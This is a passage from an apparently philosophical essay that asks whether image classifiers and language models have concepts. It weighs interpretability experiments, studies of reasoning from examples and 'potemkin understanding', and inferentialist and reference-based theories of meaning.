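
| Test | What a network had to do | Result |
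|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Base its labels on the features that define each category | Passed, with about 98% correct |
| Reusable types | Represent "vertical" in the same way in new combinations | Broadly passed, with about 75% correct in the harder version |
| Modularity | Keep "oval" intact when "horizontal" is removed | Largely passed |
| Causation | Lose the ability to tell layouts apart when layout is removed | All five failed |

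The grounding result depended on the training pictures. When the researchers made colour a misleading clue, for example by making 99 per cent of daxes red, the pretrained networks' accuracy fell to about 75 per cent on pictures where colour no longer helped. That is still far above the 5.6 per cent expected from guessing, which suggests that their earlier training had biased them towards shape over colour.

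For the causal test, Lovering and Pavlick removed the information about layout from a network's internal state. A separate detector could no longer find the layout, but the part of the system that produced labels still distinguished categories by layout far more often than chance. The labels apparently did not depend on the layout information that the detector had found. One possible explanation is that the network has a further state for the whole category, and produces the label "dax" from that state without using its states for "oval" and "horizontal". Fodor would object, because he thinks that complex thoughts get their content from their parts.

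The method may also explain the failure. It removed only information that a simple linear classifier could detect, and the main results come from a single round of removal. Further rounds damaged all the features, including those the researchers wanted to keep. They also checked whether the networks combined the parts at an earlier layer. The overall error rates were about what this would produce, but in most of the networks the errors fell on different pictures until the final layer. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the parts cause the labels, but it doesn't rule this out. Newer ways of intervening on a network's states, which researchers also use on language models, might give a clearer answer.

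### What captions add

CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text. Training adjusts both so that a photograph produces a list of numbers similar to its own caption's and unlike those of other captions. To classify a new photograph, a user compares it with a phrase for each possible label. Swapping "heron" and "teapot" would now make a difference, because the system processes the words themselves.

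This relates each label to others, but similarity is a poor substitute for inference. "Heron" is as similar to "bird" as "bird" is to "heron", but the inference holds only from "heron" to "bird". In *The LLM Bottleneck*, Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) tested how well models connect a species with the wider groups it belongs to. They showed the models photographs of 200 bird species and asked separately for the order, family, genus and species, with four options each time. The first three models in the table compare images with phrases. The others pass information from an image to a large language model, which produces the answer.

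| Model | Species correct (%) | All four levels correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 80.4 | 4.3 |
| SigLIP | 73.8 | 23.2 |
| BioCLIP 2, a specialist in biology | 92.9 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.0 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.6 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 82.0 |

OpenCLIP was better than Qwen2.5-VL-72B at naming the species but far worse at placing it in the higher levels of biological classification. It got all four levels right only slightly more often than the roughly 1.3 per cent expected if it had guessed at random for the three higher levels. The wrong options were the labels that looked most plausible for each photograph, which made the task harder than random options would have. Even so, anyone who recognised a grey heron and knew how biologists classify it would have answered all four questions correctly.

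Tan and colleagues looked for the source of the errors in the open models that include a language model. Simple classifiers they trained on the image features could recover the higher groups, so the features contained that information. The language models often failed even on text-only questions. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (2026) also found that such models often name a species correctly but get its family or order wrong, and that they became more consistent when the prompt included the species. This suggests that a model can use a label as a premise when someone supplies it, but doesn't reliably do so after recognising the species itself.

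The largest current gap is between recognising a name and recalling it. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tested 18 models and found that they could pick out a correct common name from four options, but averaged 0.039 out of 1 when they had to produce the name themselves. The best of them scored only 0.269 on scientific names, compared with 0.544 for BioCLIP 2.

Testing whether images add any inferences requires comparing a language model with a version of itself also trained on images. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven such pairs in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*. They described scenes in words and asked questions that required knowing, for instance, that a dog is a mammal. To get credit, a model also had to reject four wrong substitutes for each correct word. In six of the seven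 pairs, the version trained on images did better, although the test contained no images.

But when Qin and colleagues asked directly whether a cat is an animal or a vehicle, the two models in most pairs did about equally well, and they arranged categories internally in almost the same way. The images had improved how the models used relations they had mostly learned from text. Connecting the heron camera to such a model would let the system infer "bird" from "heron", but that inference would come mainly from the language model.

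## Do language models reason with what they learn from examples?

A language model is a program trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its training text contains many sentences like "Herons are birds", so when it outputs that a heron is a bird, it may only be repeating them. A stricter test would teach the model something only through examples, using a name absent from its training text, and then ask for conclusions that the examples did not state.

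### The city with a number for a name

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran such a test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos each a label such as "City 50337". Then they fine-tuned the models, meaning they trained them further on a narrow set of new texts. Each text gave only the distance or compass direction between a labelled city and a known one, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney.

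One distance barely narrows down the city's location, because the places 16,900 kilometres from Sydney form a circle. A second distance, from another city, narrows it to the two points where the circles cross, and a third usually rules out one of them. The researchers added noise to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so a model couldn't identify Paris from nearby cities. The 5,045 texts about the city were enough to identify it, but only when combined.

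The researchers then asked what the label stood for, without including distances in the prompt or letting the models write out their reasoning. Ten fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 named the right city 56 per cent of the time on average. When asked which food people commonly eat there, with foods from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, they gave the right food a probability of 57 per cent. To answer, a model has to connect the label to a country and the country to a food, and the camera can't make even the first connection.

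The models' knowledge was uneven, though. Their estimates of the distance to faraway cities were off by 283 kilometres on average, but their estimates were worse for cities less than 2,000 kilometres away. A person who had worked out that City 50337 was Paris would find nearby London one of the easier cases. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble producing short distances because the training texts contained none.

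In another task, the examples were inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions with random six-letter names. GPT-3.5 learned to write definitions for most of the simpler ones. In a separate run, it could do this even for x + 883, which is unlikely to be common in its original training text. It struggled with functions that both multiply and add. It was also weak at applying one learned function to the result of another, even though the researchers had trained it on such combinations of other functions. Here it beat the baseline by only 6 per cent, where the baseline was roughly how often a model would give the same answer when asked about a different function. This difficulty with combining functions is more serious than a few missed definitions, because free combination separates the birdwatcher's use of her state from the sprinkler's.

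The models also did poorly when the examples came from two unnamed functions, though still better than the baseline. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a name may help a model store what it learns. Weiskopf's learner similarly needs a symbol for herons before she can gather facts about them.

### The same examples in the prompt

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but putting examples in the prompt does not. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training texts in GPT-3.5's prompt, the model essentially failed to identify the cities, though it did better than the baseline on the functions.

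The fine-tuned models probably identified the city during training, rather than memorising the distances and solving the puzzle each time someone asked about the city, because GPT-3.5 couldn't solve it even with the distances in the prompt. The comparison is weak evidence that models generally learn less from prompts than from fine-tuning. The researchers chose the tasks to show off fine-tuning and didn't let the model reason in writing, and GPT-4 did better with prompts in their early trials.

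### What fine-tuning adds to the model

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, tried the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model whose weights are public. They kept the original weights fixed and trained small add-ons to the layers through which the model processes text. With an add-on in every layer, the model learned the training task but almost never drew the further conclusions, whereas it often drew them with a single add-on in a well-chosen layer. The effect therefore also occurs outside OpenAI's models, but it can disappear when the training method changes.

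The add-on produced almost the same vector whatever the text was about, varying mainly in size and sign. The researchers then trained a single vector from scratch, added it only where the city's label appeared, and got results at least as good. They hypothesize that the model already has a representation of Tokyo, which other parts use to answer questions about Tokyo, and that training steers the label towards it.

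If they are right, the examples taught the model only what the label referred to, and everything it could conclude about the city came from its earlier training on text. The model would be like the reader who has never seen a heron until someone points one out on the river. She can now conclude a great deal about the bird she sees, but she learned almost none of it by looking. The model would still be reasoning with something it learned from examples, but that is a smaller achievement than learning an unfamiliar kind from examples and working out what follows from belonging to it.

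One result doesn't fit the hypothesis neatly. The obvious way to steer a label towards a known concept is to add the difference between the model's usual state for the concept and its state for the label. That vector works in the early layers, but the trained vectors were usually very different from it and differed between training runs. There seem to be several ways to get from the label to the right answers, and it isn't clear what they have in common.

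### The reversal curse

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", and named this the reversal curse. For example, if the training text always gives a fact in the order "The warden of the reserve is Ines Duarte", a model with the curse could complete "The warden of the reserve is" but not "Ines Duarte is". Anyone who understood the original sentence could complete both, so the result looked like strong evidence that models store strings of words and don't reason with them.

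In the function task, by contrast, GPT-3.5 could work back from an output to its input, even though the training examples always ran from input to output. Treutlein and colleagues think this was possible because the functions were simple, not arbitrary links between unfamiliar names, and because the model could already invert functions. A model can therefore reverse some learned relations with the help of other things it has learned. The 2023 finding also concerns models that are now several generations old, so it is poor evidence about current systems.

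### Why change a state instead of just finding it?

A right answer doesn't show how a model reached it. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have learned that "Austin" tends to follow "capital" and "Dallas".

To learn whether the model uses its internal state for Texas as a premise, a researcher has to change that state and see whether the conclusion changes too. Finding the state isn't enough, because the word "Dallas" might trigger it while the answer comes from the shortcut. The state would then accompany the answer without causing it, as a falling barometer accompanies a storm.

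Replacing the model's representation of a state is more informative than deleting it, because deletion may damage the model, and a damaged model can give a wrong answer for many reasons. If the researcher replaces Texas with California, the model should now answer Sacramento, one specific capital out of fifty. The prompt still mentions Dallas, so a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" would still produce Austin.

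Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues carried out this experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a partial copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as Texas, and traced how the features affected one another. Then they tested the trace on the original model. Suppressing the features for Dallas weakened those for Texas but barely affected those for saying the name of a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Lovering and Pavlick had tested five image classifiers for this kind of causal link, and all five failed.

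The swap is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can use an unspoken intermediate step as a premise, but not that it usually does. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut operating alongside the two steps. They say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from these successes.

Wang and colleagues' single vector was also an intervention. They changed nothing else in the model, so the vector must have caused its correct answers about the city. In their experiment, the state came from examples alone.

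### One state, many conclusions

A state that always led to "Austin" would be no more flexible than the farmer's sprinkler. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked whether one state can serve many purposes. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The Jacobian lens is a method for finding states that a model is ready to put into words. It measures how a small change to the state at one layer would change the state at the final layer, from which the model computes a score for every token it could output. In symbols, the lens for layer ℓ is the average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ, where h is the state, taken over many positions in a thousand texts. In a text about counting legs, the state for a spider might make the model more likely to output "eight". Averaging over all sorts of texts removes such effects of context and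 leaves a general readiness to say "spider". The lens thus assigns each token in the vocabulary its own direction in the model's state.

To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how far the state extends in each concept's direction, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the state unchanged. If a state has 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it has 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant" after the swap. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8" before this swap and "6" after it.

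Over 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect at an earlier stage of processing than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "ant" already partly encoded "6", in which case the swap would have inserted the answer along with the animal.

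The researchers then made the same swap in prompts that asked different questions. After they exchanged "France" for "China", the model answered questions about France's capital, language and continent with China's. They tried 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, with 12 swaps for each. The model's top answer matched the prediction in 76 of the 192 trials, or 40 per cent, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. In most failures, the original concept was only weakly present in the lens before the swap, so the model may have been using some other state, or the lens may have missed the right one.

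Forty per cent is modest, but nobody trained the model to respond to these swaps, and a single fixed connection couldn't produce the successes. One state for France contributed to several different conclusions, depending on the rest of the prompt, which is much closer to what the birdwatcher does than to what the sprinkler does.

Another of their experiments shows that a state can be present in a model during a task without the task depending on it. The researchers gave the model passages in various languages and applied the same swap while it did different tasks. When the passage was in Spanish, they replaced the model's state for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens detected "Spanish" about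 as often in both tasks, but only the question about authors depended on it. The model must have some other way of keeping to Spanish when it writes, much as a listener can tell "bad" from "dad" without reasoning with a concept of "d".

Suppressing the ten strongest directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, reduced the model's score on two-step questions almost to zero. The model could still judge whether a review was positive, pick the odd one out and answer multiple-choice questions nearly as well as before. This seems to be a rough division between sorting and reasoning, with exceptions, because translation and trivia recall also got worse. The model also did better on arithmetic problems when it could write out the steps, presumably because the written steps contained the information that the suppressed states would have held.

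The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, which "grey heron" probably doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues were also studying their own company's models. The study did get some outside scrutiny, since the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that it changed partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. Neither their questions nor this reproduction is an independent repetition of the main experiments.

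### Right definitions, wrong examples

If models can use one concept in so many ways, it is odd that they also fail at uses that look easier. When asked what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

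Mancoridis and colleagues start from how people misunderstand concepts. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake when defining haikus and when writing them. Because people's misunderstandings are consistent in this way, a teacher can detect them with a few questions. A keystone, as the paper uses the term, is a minimal set of questions that no person who misunderstands the concept could answer all correctly. If a model can answer them all correctly and still misapply the concept, its mistakes don't follow the human pattern, and an exam designed for people isn't a valid test of what it understands.

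The researchers used definitions as keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions in 211 of 224 cases (94.2 per cent). The researchers then gave each model three kinds of task that used the concepts it had defined correctly.

| Task | Wrong answers overall (%) | Best model (%) | Worst model (%) |
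|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether something is an example | 28 | 24 (DeepSeek-R1) | 33 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 40 | 23 (Claude 3.5) | 62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40 | 29 (Claude 3.5) | 52 (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

The published error rate for the first task is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers so that guessing would score 1. The table gives the share before doubling, for which guessing would score 50 per cent.

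These models have roughly the opposite problem from the camera, since they can define a category but missort many cases. An inferentialist can't take the definition as proof that a model has the concept, because the concept also requires inferences such as the one from "This poem is ABAB" to "Its first and third lines rhyme." A model that produces the rule and then breaks it isn't using the rule to constrain what it does next.

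A second experiment tested whether the models were consistent. Each model produced an intended example or non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it was an example. The judgement contradicted the intention about 32 per cent of the time for GPT-4o, but less than 2 per cent of the time for o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason in writing before it answers.

### Would people do better?

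Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give their tasks to people. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students memorise definitions for exams all the time without being able to apply them. If so, a correct definition isn't a keystone for people either, and the contrast with models is much weaker. The post also complains that doubling the scores makes the failures look larger, but it wrongly halves all three rates when the researchers had doubled only one. It also mocks the use of Reddit posts about overreacting as material for the concepts from psychology, where even experts might disagree about what counts as an example.

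The missing comparison with people is the most damaging of these points. People also show a gap between defining a concept and using it, though usually in the other direction, since those who have mastered a concept are often bad at defining it. Mancoridis and colleagues reply in part by showing failures that a person who understood the concept would be very unlikely to make. They also ran a simulation in which a model passed only if it classified several examples correctly as well as giving the definition. With this stricter requirement, its later answers were only modestly better. Even the critic doubts that people would get 20 to 30 per cent of such questions wrong. That doubt seems fair for rhymes and haikus, but less obviously so for game theory.

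### Newer models

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and there seems to be no published repetition of the 32-concept test on models from 2026. The nearest thing is an adaptation by Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, which also tests learning from examples in the prompt. It uses puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a well-known collection in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule for turning one grid into another. Normally a model has only to apply the rule to a new grid. Beger and colleagues also asked five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to do five other things with it:

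- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs follows it
- make up a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
- work back from a finished grid to one that could have produced it

The three models just named solved 84 to 89 per cent of 400 puzzles in the normal way, and the other two solved 73 and 63 per cent. The models passed all five further tests on only 21 to 58 per cent of these puzzles, and on 1 to 8 per cent of 50 new handmade puzzles.

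Part of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 85 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 44 per cent of the time. Some answers marked wrong may also be right, because a pair that breaks the intended rule can follow another rule that fits the examples equally well, as in the earlier example of the 64 ways of grouping ten objects. The models mostly ran on low reasoning settings, and the researchers didn't formally test people on the five tasks. But requiring five passes can't explain why models often contradicted their own rule even when they had written a correct program for it. GPT-5.4's results also varied between runs. It passed 185 puzzles the first time and 188 the second, but only 146 both times.

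Newer systems can also mishandle definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models would notice falsified definitions of technical terms, and found 69 that every model accepted. In some cases a model identified the problem in its written reasoning and accepted the definition anyway. Some of the changes were slight, such as leaving out which component had to fail before a standby took over, and a charitable human reader might accept those definitions. Still, a model that writes down a good reason to reject a definition and then accepts the definition isn't using that reason as a premise.

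A model may fail like this and still have the concept. GPT-4o's poem went wrong, but the model could still answer correctly that "out" doesn't rhyme with "soft". *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a model may have all the abilities we expect to go together in a person, but that these may be poorly connected. The model's answers alone don't show whether its machinery for rhyming was missing, present but unused, or working correctly until something else overrode it. Swapping states could help distinguish these possibilities. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night" and found "fight" in the lens before the model began the second line, which ended with "the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light", changing the preceding word to suit the new rhyme.

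## Is the inferential role found in language models the kind that concepts require?

When researchers replaced a model's state for France with one for China, its answers about the country's capital, language and continent often changed to match. If an inferential role consists of causal relations inside a thinker, as Harman and Block thought, the state for France has at least part of one. Brandom would still ask whether the model is committed to anything it outputs. Philosophers who start from reference would ask why we should take any of the output to be about France.

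### How much meaning can text supply?

In 2022 the cognitive scientists Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that language models may learn much of what makes words meaningful. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain that the argument starts from concepts such as justice and a perpetual motion machine. Nobody can point at justice, and no perpetual motion machine exists, yet people understand both. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that such concepts get their meaning from their relations to other concepts. For example, someone who knows that a perpetual motion machine would run forever without fuel can infer that anyone selling one is probably a fraud. People rely on such relations whenever they write, so a system could learn them from text without seeing anything.

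Explaining meaning by inferential role works better for "justice" than for "heron". Suppose that on Block's duplicate planet the birds by the rivers look and behave like herons but have different ancestors, and people have written exactly the same texts as we have. The same training would produce the same model on Earth and its duplicate, so the relations among the model's states can't determine which birds it represents. Piantadosi and Hill could accept this, because they challenge only the idea that reference comes first in explaining meaning.

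Block's own theory is harder for language models to satisfy. In his version, a concept's role runs from sensory input through reasoning to behaviour, and a system that deals only in text has at most the reasoning part. Millière and Buckner also think it unclear whether the correlations a model learns amount to a role in reasoning or only simulate one. But they warn against settling this by pointing out that models learn by predicting tokens. They call it the redescription fallacy to conclude from this that models do nothing else. Similarly, natural selection favoured ancestors who left more offspring, but it doesn't follow that everything people do is reproduction.

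The evidence about what models do is mixed. Millière and Buckner cite research in which language models developed a mechanism for syllogisms that works on any topic. However, the models' stored knowledge can override this mechanism. For example, a model might reject the valid inference from "All birds can fly" and "Penguins are birds" to "Penguins can fly" because the conclusion is false. People make similar mistakes, and are more willing to accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion. If a concept's inferential role had to be free of such interference, people wouldn't have concepts either.

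### Brandom without a mind

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's theory explains the meaning of a model's words better than the usual alternative, on which a word's meaning is just the range of contexts it occurs in. They see an advantage in the fact that Brandom starts with the norms of a shared language and explains thought afterwards. Anyone who applies Grice's theory to a model must first decide whether the model has intentions, whereas Arai and Tsugawa think Brandom's theory lets them stay neutral about this.

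Arai and Tsugawa look for the source of the norms in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this stage of training, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Its error on each pair is −ln σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where *r*₁ is the score of the preferred answer, *r*₂ is the score of the other, and σ(*z*) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If it scores the preferred answer 3 and the other 1, the error is 0.13, and if it reverses the scores, the error is 2.13. The language model then learns to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for differing too much from its earlier behaviour. Arai and Tsugawa use this kind of interaction to support a consensus theory of truth for language models.

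But raters can agree on a mistake. If they all took herons for storks, training would reward the model for making the same mistake. A rater may also prefer an answer because it is polite or well organised, whether or not its conclusion follows. Arai and Tsugawa themselves acknowledge significant tensions between Brandom's philosophy and the way these models process language.

### Fitting a rule and following one

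Other readers of Brandom reach the opposite conclusion. "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" argues that language models fit the rules of inference without following them, just as a river fits the rule "run downhill" without following it. If the river ran uphill, it wouldn't have made a mistake. Sambrotta (2026) defends this argument in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*. On this view, however well a model's outputs match what a competent speaker would say, the model has not undertaken a commitment or become answerable for one.

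Sambrotta argues partly from how people learn to speak. Adults who correct a child treat her as having said something she must defend or take back. Fine-tuning also corrects a model, but Sambrotta says it teaches only which words tend to go together, which is a different sort of norm.

The argument from training is weaker than it looks because it comes close to the redescription fallacy, inferring what a model can do from the way it learned. It also fits poorly with Sellars's view that a child's trained habits only later become concepts. If a child can go from merely conforming to rules to following them, we need a reason other than training to say that a machine can't.

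The point about answerability is better, but it raises another difficulty. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, argues that an AI system belongs among those who reason if it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons, however complicated its network is. Sambrotta replies, in effect, that a system could seem to play the game without playing it, and that behaviour alone can't show which it is doing. But Brandom explains commitments by how people treat one another, and people already treat some things without minds as committed, as when a customer holds a company to its contract. If people began to hold models to their claims, Sambrotta would need to explain what was still missing.

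### What would count as undertaking a commitment?

Suppose a model tells the farmer that the bird by his pond is a heron, and he replies that it has a screw through its foot. To count as committed to its claim, the model must at least treat the screw as a reason against it, and must stick to the claim if his only objection is that he doesn't like herons. A model that backed down in both cases would just be agreeing with the farmer.

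When the model withdraws the claim, it should also withdraw anything that rested on it alone, such as advice to the farmer to cover the pond. The withdrawal should carry over to later conversations too. Many chatbots start each conversation afresh, so a user can correct one on Monday and get the same mistake on Tuesday. Perhaps the commitments belonged only to the conversation and not to the model, but then the farmer has nothing to hold to them once the conversation ends.

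A model can write down a reason that plays no part in its answer. Millière and Buckner report that some models improve even when researchers train them on written reasoning that is invalid or nonsensical. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad asks whether a model that explains itself is giving reasons in Brandom's sense or only producing text shaped like them. Boghossian holds that a thinker makes an inference only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion.

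Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, distinguishes sensitivity to norms from responsibility for meeting them. On this view, language models are sensitive to norms, since they adjust and repair what they have said when someone challenges it, but they don't take responsibility for their claims. Leighton worries that confusing the two will let developers and companies blame the model for harm that they should answer for.

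Sambrotta denies that a model speaks for its company the way a press officer does, because there is usually nobody in particular on whose behalf the model is speaking. Sambrotta also denies that models make rudimentary assertions the way small children do, because even that would require some sensitivity to what follows from what. Leighton's distinction seems more accurate here, because a model that changes its conclusions when its premises change has some of that sensitivity, even if it can't be responsible for anything.

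In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) proposes a moral requirement for assertion. Some philosophers ask why an airport announcement that is an assertion when an employee makes it wouldn't be one when a computer plays the same words. Almotahari answers that, in paradigm cases, people who assert things pass on knowledge by cooperating. A cooperative speaker considers what her listener wants to know and tries to get it right for him. This is a kind of respect, and in a joint activity we owe respect to those who show it to us. Almotahari argues that we don't owe respect to current language models, so they can't be showing it to us and therefore can't make assertions. A person may still learn things from a model, perhaps as she learns the time from a reliable clock.

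The argument is valid, but its claim about language depends on a moral claim that is at least as controversial. Anyone unsure whether we owe models anything should be equally unsure whether models can make assertions.

### Which bat?

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models don't have them. This objection would arise before the question of commitment.

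In an example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a bat used in sport, so they naturally take her to mean that kind of bat, which would make her statement true. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. Her intention, not the most reasonable interpretation, determines which kind of bat she was talking about. If a model outputs "There is a crane by the river" with no intention behind it, nothing determines whether the sentence is about a bird or a machine.

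They extend the argument to words that aren't ambiguous. Any sound could have meant anything, and what it means depends on a convention that varies from place to place. In Canada a boot is footwear, while in Britain it can also be the trunk of a car. A speaker's intentions settle which convention she is using, but they aren't enough by themselves. Sita can't use "boot" for the trunk of a car in Toronto if she has no reason to think her listeners will understand.

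In response to arguments of this kind, Leighton replies that much speech doesn't need elaborate intentions. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" makes herself understood long before she can intend anyone to recognise her intention. This reply is effective against Grice, who requires the speaker to intend the listener to recognise her intentions. It is less effective against the bat example, where the speaker seems to need only a simple intention to talk about the animal.

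A language model may have an internal state that does the same job as a speaker's intention to use "crane" for the bird. If the model goes on to describe the crane's nest, something in it has distinguished the bird from the machine. Replacing that state with one for the machine might make the model describe a building site instead. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that the state was an intention to talk about birds, because they hold that a system that has learned only from text has no information about the things words refer to. Their case then depends on whether text can connect a system to the world.

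### Inherited reference

Someone who thinks herons are fish can still refer to herons, because they learned the word through a chain of speakers going back to people who encountered the birds. Kripke and Putnam explained reference by such chains. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that language models may be part of these chains, because their training text was written by people whose words already refer. The models would not need direct contact with herons, but they would have to count as members of the linguistic community.

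Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that speakers can leave the meaning of a word to others. Someone who overhears that a bat is stuck in the window can repeat it without knowing whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment. But they think people rarely use ambiguous words this way, and that a speaker who isn't relying on somebody else must have one meaning in mind.

Kripke also required a speaker to intend to use a name for the same thing as the person she learned it from. According to Millière and Buckner, Steffen Koch thinks that a model's design can replace this intention, because its makers built it to continue the patterns in what people wrote. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement and allows mechanical repetition to pass on reference. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald treat models as a cultural technology whose outputs get their meaning from human writing, but they raise a difficult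 case. A model can draw a picture out of typed characters and make up a name for part of it. No chain leads back from the new name, so it can't have inherited its reference. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that we might credit the model with an intention if that best explains what it does.

If mechanical repetition is enough for a word to inherit its reference, then inherited reference shows little about whether a system has concepts. On that view, the parrot's "red" may refer to red and the camera's "heron" to herons, but the parrot still has no concept of red. The model differs from both in what it can do with the word. In *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, Poibeau makes the related point that a model can refer successfully and still produce falsehoods, and turns from reference to commitment and accountability.

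### Can a machine share our concept of a headache?

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that language models could share our concepts as well as our words. People can share a concept even if some of them understand it badly, because its content partly depends on how others use the word. In his view, a lack of perception is one more way of understanding something badly. A medical chatbot could therefore share our concept of a headache without ever having had one, although it would associate very different things with that concept than a patient does.

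Butlin holds that a chatbot that uses the word "headache" can represent headaches only if its job has to do with them, as a diagnostic chatbot's does, and it can also combine its representations freely. GPT-3, an earlier model whose job was only to continue text, didn't qualify. It could answer many trivia questions correctly, but Butlin thought it might represent only which sentences were likely, not the facts they describe.

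Millière and Buckner counter this with an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that later training can give a model the right sort of job. When people reward accurate answers, training favours internal states that help the model get the facts right. If this is correct, Butlin's reason for excluding GPT-3 doesn't apply to models trained this way. But the job of these models may be only to seem accurate, since a rater who can't tell a heron from a crane will reward any answer that sounds right.

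### What do perception and action add?

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get around the problem of connecting words to the world without solving it. They compare what a well-informed person could conclude from reliable content with what a user can conclude from a model's output. The output is sound if the well-informed person could conclude everything it implies, and otherwise the model has hallucinated. On this definition, a correct guess that goes beyond the evidence is a hallucination, but repeating a mistake found in all the reliable sources is not.

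A person can also consult her own experience, which has no counterpart in the model's half of Floridi and colleagues' diagram. Even a reader who has never seen a heron has seen water and frogs, whereas a model that has learned only from text relies on descriptions for everything. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that the model understands nothing. Floridi and colleagues deliberately leave out how models work inside, so their analysis can't establish whether a model has states that function as concepts.

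Many current systems can draw on more than text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that combine a language model with a program called a harness, which passes the model information, carries out its actions and reports the results. These systems can browse the web or run code, and some also process images. These abilities give the model the inputs and outputs that Block's theory requires. If the images come from a camera on our Earth, they also connect the model's state for herons to our birds rather than to the ones on the duplicate planet.

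But the heron camera has always had images, and they haven't given it a concept. Millière and Buckner say it would follow from Mollo and Millière's argument that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for a model to represent the world. What matters is whether the model's training selected states for representing it.

A system that can act can also discover its mistakes from the results, without a person pointing them out. Suppose the farmer lets such a system control his camera and his sprinkler. It identifies a heron and turns on the water, but the bird doesn't move. If it then concludes that the bird is probably a decoy and turns the water off, it has used what happened as a reason against its own claim. This still doesn't make the system answerable to the farmer, but its reasoning no longer depends only on what people have written.

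### Inference without tracking

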